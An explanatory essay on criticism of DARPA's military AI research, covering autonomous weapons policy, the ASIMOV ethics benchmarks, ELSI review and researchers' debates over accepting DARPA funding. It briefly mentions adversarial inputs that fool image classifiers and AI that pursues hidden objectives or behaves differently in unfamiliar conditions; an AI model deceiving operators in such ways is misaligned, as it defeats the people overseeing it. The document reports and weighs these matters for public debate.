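# Criticism of DARPA's AI research: autonomous weapons, dual use and researchers' objections

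## What DARPA does in AI and why it is criticised

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, pays universities and companies to do high-risk military research. It has funded artificial intelligence since the early 1960s, and its money helped to build the field in American universities. Critics, many of them computer scientists, fear above all that this work will help to produce autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. DARPA's managers reply that an adversary may force American troops to rely on AI, so it needs to be dependable.

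### How the agency works

The United States founded DARPA in 1958, months after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and the agency still gives its mission as "to create and prevent technological surprise". It runs no laboratories. Its work centres on programme managers, specialists who typically come from universities or companies and stay for three to five years. About 100 of them oversaw the whole budget, according to *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.

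A programme usually starts with one manager's idea. The manager publishes a solicitation, a public call for the research DARPA wants to fund, and picks among the proposals, with or without outside peer review. The winners, whom DARPA calls "performers", work for a fixed term of about three to five years against milestones the manager has already set. If the idea fails, the manager can stop the work early and move the money elsewhere, provided the agency's leaders agree. In fiscal year 2020, companies performed 62 percent of DARPA's research by value, and universities performed 18 percent, worth $668 million.

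DARPA's role ends roughly when someone has shown that a technology can work. Military services, other Pentagon offices or commercial firms then have to turn it into equipment, and they sometimes decline. The Air Force at first resisted stealth aircraft, now one of the achievements DARPA is proudest of. The agency therefore develops technology without deciding whether or how the military will use it.

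That division of labour is not strict, since the services tell DARPA what they need. Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in a 2024 talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that some programmes exist to give soldiers a new capability as fast as possible (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*). People also move between the two sides. Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director since May 2025, was earlier chief engineer of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance imagery with AI.

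The Pentagon classifies its research spending by how close the work is to practical use. Basic research (budget category 6.1) aims at understanding, without a specific application in mind. Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet a recognised military need, and advanced technology development (6.3) is closer still to working equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, basic research made up 15 percent of DARPA's budget in fiscal year 2021, up from 3 percent in 1996. Applied research made up 39 percent in 2021 and advanced technology development 44 percent. These categories don't show why the sponsor funds the work. Turek said that when DARPA sets out to create a new research community, it starts from a gap it perceives in the military's own capabilities or understanding, rather than simply seeding money as the civilian National Science Foundation might.

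Much of the technology that DARPA funds is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The internet is the best-known example. A company may commercialise a DARPA result, and the Pentagon may later buy the product, which Turek said is sometimes the most efficient way to spread a technology through the armed forces. This makes it hard for researchers to foresee how their work will eventually be used, whoever funded it.

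### Strategic Computing and the critique of 1984

The first organised objection to DARPA's AI work came from computer scientists. In October 1983 the agency published its plan for Strategic Computing, a programme it expected to cost about $600 million over five years. The plan tied research on chips, machine vision, speech and expert systems (programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists) to one demonstration each for the Army, Air Force and Navy. The Army was to get a vehicle that could find its own way across country. The Air Force project was a "pilot's associate", a program to advise fighter pilots in combat. The Navy project was battle management software to help the commander of a carrier group work out what an enemy was doing and choose a response.

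DARPA's planners argued that weapons had become too fast for human staffs to keep up with unaided, and battles too unpredictable for computers with rigid programs to be of much help. They thought machines that could reason about new situations might cope with both problems.

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman answered in 1984 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of computer scientists' worries about nuclear war. Ornstein had himself helped to build the ARPANET, the DARPA network from which the internet developed.

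The critics agreed with DARPA that war is unpredictable, but saw this as a reason against relying on AI rather than for it. They argued that a computer system works within its designers' assumptions about the situations it will meet, and that war will produce situations they did not anticipate. People can then use common sense and a general understanding of what is happening, but the AI of the time had neither. Testing could not solve this problem, because nobody can rehearse a real war and a simulation contains only the surprises its designers thought of. More computing power would not help much either, because a lack of it was not the cause.

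The nuclear case alarmed the critics most. DARPA's plan had mentioned defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme example, in which events would move so fast that commanders would have to rely almost completely on automation. The critics thought that promising intelligent machines would give politicians and the public a false sense of security, and so make it easier to hand over to machines decisions that people ought to make.

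DARPA went ahead and built a land vehicle that learned to follow roads at low speed, but it dropped the project before the end of the decade. This supports the critics' low opinion of 1980s machines, but it is weak evidence for their broader claim about the gap between any design and an actual war. AI has since become far more capable, so an argument based on the technology of 1984 carries little weight now. The argument about testing holds up better. Turek made a related point forty years later, when he explained why air combat suited early experiments with autonomy. He said that physics constrains what an aircraft can do and that no child runs out in front of it, and he guessed that the air held fewer "unknown unknowns" than a road. On that reasoning, success in the air is a poor guide to how a system would behave in a crowded town.

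### From AI Next to "AI that we can bet our lives on"

DARPA has since adopted unreliability, the critics' chief complaint in 1984, as its declared research problem. In September 2018 Steven Walker, then its director, announced AI Next, a campaign worth up to $2 billion over five years. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, described it at the time as the military's largest investment in AI to date. DARPA already had about 25 AI research programmes. It planned to spend some of the new money on grants of up to $1 million each for work on systems that understand context.

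Walker gave the example of a program that identifies targets. A soldier who wanted to know why it had identified something as a target would see only a percentage, the estimated probability that the program was right. DARPA wanted "explainable AI", which would also show the reasons for the choice.

According to an August 2018 Pentagon strategy document quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, AI systems were already technically able to choose targets and fire. Commanders hesitated to give up control, partly because they lacked confidence in machine reasoning on a battlefield full of things the designers had not foreseen. DARPA presented its campaign as a way to make commanders trust and accept such systems more. If those doubts were well founded, research that removes their cause makes weapons safer, but it also removes a reason not to use them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who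 had worked on AI at the Pentagon, thought senior leaders would be more likely to want systems that could prove they had common sense.

By March 2024 this aim had a slogan. Turek told his audience at CSIS that "something like 70 percent" of DARPA's programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form. His own office, he said, was looking for highly trustworthy AI, "AI that we can bet our lives on", without that being a foolish thing to do. Trustworthy AI in this sense is AI reliable and understandable enough for people to stake their lives on it. He contrasted it with the commercial products of the day, which might summarise documents well enough but were, for many purposes, a long way from a life-or-death decision, or even from a life-or-death recommendation that a person would then have to accept or reject. The Pentagon's own news report, the U.S. Department of War's *DARPA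 Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024), kept the recommendations and left out the decisions. (Department of War is a name that the Pentagon has also used since September 2025.)

The programmes that Turek described give the slogan some content:

- Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception built defences against inputs designed to fool a machine, such as a sticker that makes an image classifier take a tank for a school bus.
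- Assured Autonomy tried to obtain mathematical guarantees about systems that learn from data. Its researchers tested one such system, for avoiding other aircraft, in a real aeroplane.
- The explainable AI programme turned up a finding about people: users whose first experiences with a system go well tend to trust it too much afterwards, and a bad start has the reverse effect. Turek wanted training that would bring trust into line with what a system can really do.

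The last of these counts in DARPA's favour, because trusting a system only as far as the facts justify will sometimes mean trusting it less. But the same talk also covered two programmes that DARPA funds alongside its work on guarantees. ACE put AI into a modified F-16 fighter and flew it in practice dogfights, and its successor is for combat beyond visual range.

DARPA's spending on AI is hard to estimate because the agency gives only overall totals, with no separate line for AI. Its budget is $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and it has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. Turek's 70 percent is a share of programmes rather than spending, and a programme in which AI plays a small part counts as much as one devoted to it. AI Next averaged at most $400 million a year, but that figure is eight years old and covered one campaign.

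### What US policy allows

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon governs them through the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before the forces field it, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent military need. The appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances. A commander can exercise it without manual control, by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

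On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary a week later to ask whether anyone had analysed how a hasty rewrite might affect American troops, allies and civilians.

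The Senate Armed Services Committee put the language about human judgment into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require a way for operators to intervene and records of how a system selected its targets. It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, the possibility that had worried the critics of 1984. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

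The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. In September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone projects under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials want it in initial operation by 1 October 2027. Not every drone is an autonomous weapon, and the command will not run DARPA, but researchers who work on autonomy for DARPA can now see that the military is eager to buy such technology on a large scale.

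The directive's safeguards do not apply at the stage where DARPA works. Horowitz, who by 2023 was the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not, does not, cover S&T", according to Breaking Defense. S&T (science and technology) is the Pentagon's name for budget categories 6.1 to 6.3, which include nearly all of DARPA's funding. The senior reviewers first see a weapon when someone proposes to develop it formally, which may be years after the research that made it possible.

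DARPA therefore largely handles ethical scrutiny itself while the research is under way. It does so under the heading of ELSI (ethical, legal and societal implications), and has recently extended this work to autonomous systems through a programme named ASIMOV. The practice is older in other fields. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2021 that DARPA required managers of its neuroscience programmes to engage an independent ELSI panel at the outset, though some critics still held that the agency did not adequately examine the moral side of its research.

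The briefing's example was Insect Allies, a programme to protect crops by using insects to carry gene-altering viruses to plants in the field. In 2018 a group of scientists and lawyers warned in *Science* that the same method could destroy crops, and that other countries might see the programme as biological weapons research. DARPA answered that its purpose was to protect the food supply, that it would test only in secure greenhouses, and that it had involved regulators from the beginning. The critics were worried about what the technique could do, whoever used it, and a statement of good intentions does not address that. They had said expressly that they did not object to military funding.

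The argument over DARPA's AI research has split into three disputes. The first is whether trustworthy AI restrains autonomous weapons or enables them by removing the doubts that have held commanders back. The second is whether researchers should take DARPA's money at all, because even basic research may serve a military purpose they cannot see. The third is whether refusing has any effect beyond changing who does the work.

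## Does trustworthy AI restrain autonomous weapons or make them acceptable?

The critics' case that trustworthy AI makes autonomous weapons acceptable has four steps:

1. Commanders hold back from using autonomous weapons because they do not trust them.
2. Research on trustworthy AI gives commanders reasons for trust, and so removes the obstacle.
3. DARPA presents this research as a contribution to ethics.
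4. People then discuss how to build such weapons well, and stop asking whether to build them.

The argument does not depend on the research being poor or the researchers insincere. Good research makes it stronger.

### Trust as a condition for using autonomy

In June 2022 DARPA invited proposals for Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a programme to build AI that people could rely on by combining systems that learn from data with systems that reason with explicit symbols and rules. Learning systems are powerful, but it is hard to see why they produce a particular output, while rule-based systems are easier to check but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. DARPA planned to test the hybrids by having a fully autonomous system build up a picture of a crowded city, including who in it was friendly, hostile or neutral.

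Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, explained its purpose in DARPA's announcement (2022). He said that trust was "key to the Department of Defense's successful adoption of autonomy", and that trust required assurance that autonomous systems would work safely and as intended. His successor, Alvaro Velasquez, said much the same in DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023).

Another programme, In the Moment, investigates the link between trust and delegation. Its researchers try to identify what makes people trust a human decision-maker, and to measure how closely an algorithm matches such a person. Their test case is battlefield triage, where even experts disagree about which casualties to treat first. Rebecca Crootof (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, described the aim as finding out whether aligning AI with human values makes people more willing to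 give it decision-making power. Crootof, a law professor, was then advising DARPA on ethics but wrote in a personal capacity.

The critics are right about what DARPA expects trust to achieve, but that doesn't show the military would be wrong to adopt the systems. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than a frightened soldier can, commanders would have good reason to trust it, and civilians would be safer. To object even then, the critics would need the fourth step.

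The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, makes a version of this argument about military AI in general. Scholars have written for years about the "responsibility gap", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Schwarz thinks attention has gone instead to designing "responsible AI" and writing requirements for it. She considers this work important, but says that it mostly concerns compliance with the laws of war and other legal rules, and that an act can be lawful without being ethical. She understands responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects and see them as human beings rather than data points. She wants people to ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future.

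A defender of DARPA could reply that compliance with the laws of war matters a great deal to the civilians those laws protect. Schwarz does not deny this, but she worries that people come to treat "responsible AI" as the whole of ethics. Whether that happens depends on what the programmes examine.

### ASIMOV: measuring the ethics of a weapon

Schwarz's complaint applies most directly to DARPA's ASIMOV programme, because its purpose is to express ethics in numbers. In its January 2024 solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, DARPA asked for benchmarks to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to behave ethically in it. The work concentrates on autonomous weapons, which DARPA regards as the hardest case.

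The starting point is five principles that the Pentagon had adopted for its own AI, which must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Each performer breaks these down into things a tester can check. "Equitable", for instance, might become "minimise bias", and the tester would then check whether developers took deliberate steps to do so. The scores are levels, like the technology readiness levels engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature an invention is. A weapon might reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable".

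The tests take place in simulation. Performers write software that generates battlefield scenes as a camera, laser sensor or radar would register them, such as an aircraft searching for a target on the ground. They then make the scene harder by cutting communications, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy use deception. Later scenarios may put civilians close to the target. The algorithm under test has to reveal some of its intermediate steps as well as its final decision. Evaluators might check whether it consulted the list of forbidden targets, estimated the harm to bystanders, looked for an alternative and could still break off the attack.

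DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves:

| Measure | Meaning | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which the benchmark returns the correct level, despite small changes to a scenario | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far performers can cut the number of inputs while keeping 90% of the first year's coverage | none | to be decided |

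These targets mainly reward consistency. In DARPA's worked example, the benchmark gives 30 of 50 similar scenarios the same score, so repeatability is 60 percent. A benchmark could do well on this measure and still be wrong every time. DARPA relies on people to decide what the correct level is, including a government evaluation team and an outside ELSI group that reviews the results.

According to The New Republic, DARPA allotted $5 million to ASIMOV in 2024 and planned $22 million for 2025, well under 1 percent of its annual budget. In December 2024, DARPA named seven organizations to carry out the work (DARPA, 2024): the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin, Saab and RTX (formerly Raytheon), three smaller technology companies, and the University of New South Wales, which has partners at Arizona State University (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring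 ethical readiness*, 2025).

A philosopher whose team had lost the competition told The New Republic that the company that was going to make the AI weapons would be paid to work out their ethics, and that this read like a headline from a satirical newspaper. The magazine put the point to Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. Asaro was unimpressed and said that contractors already set the ethical terms for their own weapons.

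Asaro objected to the method. An AI system can practise a task such as chess billions of times, but he said that ethics "isn't quantitative". People develop moral character over a lifetime by learning from their bad decisions and making better ones. On this view, a machine that scored well on every ASIMOV scenario would have shown that it could follow rules, but not that it had a conscience.

DARPA's first answer is that ASIMOV builds no weapons and develops no autonomous systems or algorithms for them. That is true, but it doesn't address the critics' concern about what makes weapons acceptable. In the solicitation, DARPA says that quantitative standards would be "critical to wider acceptance of autonomy" and compares them with the standards that came before the spread of Bluetooth and wifi.

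Crootof gave a better answer when she told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. She said she was not claiming that DARPA thought one could. T. J. Klausutis, who managed the programme, likewise said that DARPA did not know whether the programme's goal was possible. If DARPA tried seriously to measure the ethics of autonomous weapons and failed, opponents of those weapons would have powerful evidence from the Pentagon's own research agency.

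That answer depends on DARPA publishing its results. DARPA promised that the work would be public and said it meant to open the eventual tools to the world. The first phase was to last 12 months, with an optional second phase of the same length, so at least the first should be over by now. As of December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results or said whether it went ahead with the second phase.

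The design of ASIMOV supports part of Schwarz's complaint. DARPA limited the programme to military doctrine, the laws of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards "that can be enumerated", and it made obedience to the commander's intent a central feature. A weapon can score poorly for attacking the wrong person, but the benchmarks don't assess whether it should have been built at all. They could still restrain the military if they showed that no existing system was fit for a crowded street, for example, and somebody acted on that result. ASIMOV does not itself create a formal standard that would oblige anyone to do so.

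### Ethical review inside DARPA

DARPA also defends its work more generally by saying that it raises ethical questions while a programme is still taking shape. In 2010 it asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a way to think through the ethical, legal and societal issues in military research. The resulting report, *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014), is largely a list of questions about everyone a technology might affect, from its users to adversaries and civilians. Some of the questions concern whether to build a technology at all, including whether American restraint might lead other countries to hold back too and whether the technology would hand too much responsibility to machines.

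The committee recommended that agencies screen proposed projects, examine the troubling ones more closely, and monitor all of them for new problems. Managers could halt a project, change it or let it proceed. But the committee also wanted the procedures to have a "light footprint". It openly acknowledged agencies' self-interest, writing that ethical issues are much more than public relations problems, "but they also definitely are public ...". In the chapter *Findings and Recommendations*, it cited DARPA's Policy Analysis Market, a plan to forecast political events by letting people trade on them. DARPA had to cancel the project after the public objected that it might reward people for terrorism.

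DARPA sought further advice in 2023, and the Institute for Progress' *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023) was one of the responses. At the start of 2024, DARPA made Crootof its first ELSI Visiting Scholar. She had spent a decade writing about new military technology and accountability for accidents in war. Her task was to turn some managers' existing habits into a regular procedure at an agency that starts about 50 programmes a year, according to DARPA's *Introducing ELSI* (2024).

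Crootof described the procedure in a podcast interview, Frazier, Crootof and Patja's *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (2024). Before DARPA settles a programme's design, an adviser meets the people planning it. They first discuss problems that could arise during the research. Then they assume that everything works and ask who will use the technology, who might be harmed or feel threatened, how an enemy could exploit it and what it might change in the long run. The adviser then makes recommendations, such as consulting a lawyer, adding a measure of success or involving the people affected. Crootof's written list of questions also covers the risks of creating the technology and of not creating it. This counts against the critics' fourth step, at least in its simplest form, because somebody at DARPA is supposed to ask whether the technology is worth building. She said it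 would be a failure if people treated the assessment as a worksheet to fill in and forget.

Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, gave another reason for the effort in DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024). She thought policymakers often knew too little about a new technology and so fell back on extreme answers, such as banning it. Opponents of autonomous weapons would reply that a ban may be the right answer even when policymakers know more.

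### A trial of ethical advice

Crootof's main evidence that the advice works comes from an earlier programme, where she served in the ELSI group. Without telling the group, DARPA had planned an experiment in which one track of the programme would follow the group's recommendations and another would not. The plan was dropped because the performers regarded the recommendations as good engineering and wanted all of them. The performer that adopted the most was the only one to meet all its technical targets and go on to the next phase. Crootof said that the programme kept to its timetable.

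She did not name the programme in the interview, but her written account of Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) matches it closely. URSA was meant to help soldiers detect threats in cities before meeting them face to face. In Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), URSA's manager, Philip Root, described a drone that would approach an unknown person, give an instruction such as "turn north" and observe the response. A human would then judge whether the person was dangerous. Root had met the ethicists before he had any engineers under contract. According to Federal Computer Week (2019), the panel of lawyers, philosophers and other academics met quarterly and gave written guidance. The panel asked for a system that explained itself better and an interface less likely to bias the operator. The changes gave operators more information and options,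 and Crootof thought they would make some kinds of accident less likely.

This is a weak experiment. DARPA lost its comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the advice made the best team succeed or the best team was just the quickest to recognize good advice. The account comes from one of the advisers. In her article on URSA, Crootof wrote only that the designers welcomed "many" of the recommendations.

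But if the advice did help, DARPA can argue that ethics and performance go together, and that careful design protects civilians as well as soldiers. Critics can argue that advice every engineer welcomes hasn't restrained anyone. The trial showed what happens when an ethicist and an engineer want the same thing, but it didn't test a recommendation that would make a system less useful to the military, or a recommendation not to build it.

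*Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020), written by two members of URSA's ethics team, supports both readings. Daniels and Williams pointed out that the laws of war require soldiers to treat an unidentified person as a civilian. This limits what a machine may do, because when it is uncertain it must check with its operator before doing anything that might cause disproportionate harm, and its designers have to leave time for the check. But they also recommended early ethical analysis because it would head off objections that "could prevent system deployment", which is almost exactly the motive that critics accuse DARPA of having.

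DARPA's case would be much stronger if it could point to a programme that an ethical review had clearly stopped. Crootof wrote that identifying bad uses "might scuttle a program", but she gave no example, and none seems to be public. The known effects of review are additions and changes, such as the code of ethics that came out of Safe Genes, a programme on controlling gene editing. But most of the programmes she assessed were still at a stage when she was not allowed to discuss them, so outsiders would probably not have heard if DARPA had dropped one.

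It is also unclear whether anyone still holds her post. DARPA advertised for a 2025 scholar, according to its *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024), and in July 2024 Crootof expected a successor to start in January 2025. DARPA does not appear to have announced one. It may have filled the post quietly or continued the assessments without it. Tompkins, who had called 2024 the "Year of ELSI", is no longer director.

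### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The Pentagon has meanwhile changed its attitude to responsible AI. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a six-page memorandum that directs the armed forces to become "AI-first". It never mentions the five principles behind ASIMOV. Its section "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" rejects "utopian idealism" and forbids models with ideological "tuning". It also directs the Pentagon to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services.

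Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out the missing principles, but noted that the strategy does not expressly withdraw the Pentagon's stated preference for human control over autonomous weapons. Commanders could therefore read the rules differently or ignore them. The effect of the new contract language soon showed in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) described the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

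The strategy complicates the argument about trust for both sides. It says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. If the Pentagon's leaders mean this, distrust is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2018 or 2022, and they may field autonomous weapons whether or not DARPA makes them trustworthy. That would weaken the first step of the critics' argument and strengthen the case for making the weapons safer. But the strategy also weakens DARPA's hope that better tests will lead to better decisions, because it counts testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by law.

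ASIMOV is especially vulnerable because it relies on the Pentagon's five principles, and Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance, including those principles, into line with the strategy. Congress may still support them. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a bill from June, includes "Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence" among its defined terms. Without such support, DARPA could develop a sound way to measure whether a weapon follows the principles after the Pentagon has stopped requiring weapons to follow them.

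## Should researchers take DARPA money? Basic research and dual use

A university researcher can take DARPA money for years without working on weapons. Computer scientists have long argued about whether that makes the money acceptable. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the best-known researchers in the field to refuse it, decided that it does not, largely because of what he had seen happen to his colleagues.

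### Kuipers and the slippery slope

Kuipers did two years of civilian service as a conscientious objector before he took up AI. After his doctorate, DARPA paid for a year of his research on cognitive maps, the knowledge people use to find their way around. When he looked for money to continue, the only interested agency "wanted to build smart cruise missiles", he told The Village Voice in 2003 (*Make Robots Not War*). He switched to AI in medicine and later explained his position in an essay, "Why don't I take military funding?"

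He called quite a lot of military research "valuable and virtuous", but he worries that grant renewals draw researchers into military work through steps that are each too small to refuse. A project starts as ordinary science. When the grant runs out, the lab's students depend on the funding, and the programme officer offers to continue the same work if the proposal includes a military example. At the next renewal, money for pure research is short, but the officer can still support the lab if it takes on an application the military needs. A few years later, the researcher is visiting commanders to persuade them that the invention will help in the field.

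John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, experienced some of this drift on a DARPA project called CASCADE, which he described in the comments on Tom Leinster's blog post *The Lie of "It's Just Math"* (2020). He joined partly because the project's first problem was how to rescue sailors who fell overboard in a yacht race. The focus then moved to "combat search and rescue". One of his students left, and eventually so did Baez, who suspected that this kind of "bait and switch" was routine. But he thought his main reason for leaving was frustration with the pace, because the project needed answers in months or even hours and his mathematics was not ready. He did not regret taking part, and the work led to new mathematics. His case supports Kuipers's point about drift, but it also shows that a researcher can leave. Leaving is easier for a professor close to retirement,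 as Baez was, than for someone with a lab to keep running.

Kuipers turned down harmless projects along with the rest because he wanted others to notice his refusal. "A testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful", he said, according to Trinity News. On this view, a refusal works by persuading people, so it can succeed even if the Pentagon can do without the research.

Joanna Bryson, another AI researcher with pacifist instincts, decided project by project whether to take military funding. In *Why I took military funding* (2016), she wrote that she had moved to England largely because she did not want to work on battlefield robots, the only thing the United States was then funding in her part of AI. In 2008 she nevertheless agreed to seek Air Force money to study how cultures vary. She thought American planners' ignorance of the subject had led to many deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.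 Bryson based the proposal on her research into the evolution of language. An acquaintance angrily told her that her own reason for studying the same subject was that nobody could use it for good or ill.

Bryson concluded that harmless basic research is a myth. She published all her software openly, so for all she knew, it was already affecting where bombs fell. If she is right, refusing DARPA's money does not stop the military from using published work. Refusing may still affect which questions researchers choose to work on.

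### What the Pentagon's calls ask for

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined how the Pentagon describes the research it wants. Lucy Suchman was one of the three critics of Strategic Computing in 1984. The researchers started with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's public grants database. They kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon and then only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search the collection, group calls that recur from year to year and sort passages by topic, then read selected documents closely. A search for "AI" in DARPA's documents gave 101 results, from which they picked calls that mentioned the battlefield.

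Widder and colleagues found that funding calls labelled basic research steer work towards military needs. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a Pentagon programme, funds "blue sky" research. Its 2024 call defines basic research as work without specific applications in mind, but immediately adds that it must be "related to long-term national security needs". The programme also aims to train students "for the defense workforce". An Army call for historically Black colleges suggested that research on laser sensing could help to aim artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that applicants learn to think about their problems as the Pentagon does, while the word "basic" lets them regard their work as unconnected with war.

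The second finding is a pattern they call "one small problem". In a funding call, DARPA praises a method, admits a flaw that stops it working in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix it. In a 2021 call, it praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. In 2010 DARPA wanted a camera for unmanned vehicles that could recognise what people were doing, such as leaving a building, and report it. In 2022 it was still looking for better machine analysis of images and video, now with a human analyst as partner.

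This second finding proves less than the first, because a medical charity also praises a promising drug, points out its side effects and pays for a better one. The Pentagon differs in that the flaws it points out are obstacles to fighting. Its officials also didn't always pay to fix a flaw. In some funding calls in 2017 and 2018, they complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, and in several they told applicants not to use it. They changed their minds around 2020.

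The first finding is stronger, but it rests only on funding calls. A call shows what a funder hopes for, but not who won the money, what they did with it or whether anyone built a weapon from the results. Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as "indicative" and say that a study of the contracts would deepen it. They also chose which documents to read closely, so their examples cannot show how common the steering is. The calls they quote to show what "basic research" means in practice come from the Army and Pentagon-wide programmes, not DARPA.

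In *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, the historian Rohde (2026) describes Project Michigan, a large Cold War contract for research on combat surveillance at the University of Michigan. The university set aside $250,000 of the contract money for its teaching faculty to do basic research with possible uses in surveillance. Psychologists then presented their studies of stress and group problem-solving as research on surveillance systems, and philosophers reworked their theories of logic to fit. Pentagon funders called this "painting projects blue".

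Rohde thinks that describing research in military terms to get funding changes the direction of whole fields. A defender might answer that the wording doesn't change the research, and that a philosopher who gets the Army to pay for logic has benefited. Kuipers's account gives some reason to believe Rohde, since his colleagues first reworded their work and later changed its subject.

### AICRAFT and the case for taking part

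The case for accepting DARPA money is strongest when the research is about safety. In March 2026 AE Studio, a technology company, invited researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to apply to AICRAFT, a small exploratory project that DARPA funds. AE Studio believed these researchers have more ideas than they have time or engineers to test. It would choose six of them and give each a $1,000 stipend and a team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would contribute about four hours. The most promising idea might get another three months.

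AE Studio called this the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment community, and hoped it would lead to much larger government investment. It argued that the military has an unusually strong interest in alignment, because it cannot field a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions.

The announcement appeared on an online forum for AI safety, where one reader objected. The reader wrote that militaries are the worst possible actors when it comes to misuse, that they want AI that is dangerous by design, and that aligning AI to a military only makes it possible to build more dangerous systems. The reader compared the announcement to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference for work on greener ways of extracting oil, and argued that an AI system would need firm principles of its own, such as peace and respect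 for the law.

Supporters of AICRAFT made two main replies. One was that the project is basic research (category 6.1), "the same category as NSF grants", so anyone who objects to it should object to all basic research on alignment. The other was that the Pentagon will build AI whether or not alignment researchers help. Supporters argued that if researchers refuse, they will avoid personal involvement, but the same systems will have fewer and worse safeguards and the world will be more dangerous.

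The comparison with the National Science Foundation (NSF) goes too far. AE Studio itself explained AICRAFT by the needs of military deployment, which is very close to what Widder and colleagues found in other calls. The 6.1 label answers the charge that the six researchers are building a weapon, but not the objector's worry about what the military would do with the research if it worked.

Steve Potter, a neuroscientist who also refused military money, kept a note on his bulletin board with an argument, adapted from the philosopher John Passmore, that a scientist who takes military funds is cheating if he knows the work will be useless to the funder, and responsible for the outcome if he knows it will be useful. Most basic researchers could say that they know neither. But Tony Tether, then DARPA's director, told The Village Voice that he enjoyed technologies "whose exact military uses are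 not clear, but their usefulness is". A researcher who knows that the sponsor thinks this way can claim not to know how the work will be used, but can hardly claim not to know that DARPA expects it to be useful.

The argument that the Pentagon will build AI anyway is better, and its 2026 strategy leaves little doubt that it will. But the argument is weak as advice to a single researcher. AICRAFT had six places, and if one good applicant stayed away, AE Studio could give the place to the next. Refusing would therefore hardly change what the Pentagon builds, and accepting would hardly make military AI safer unless the researcher's idea was much better than the replacement's and someone in the armed forces eventually adopted it.

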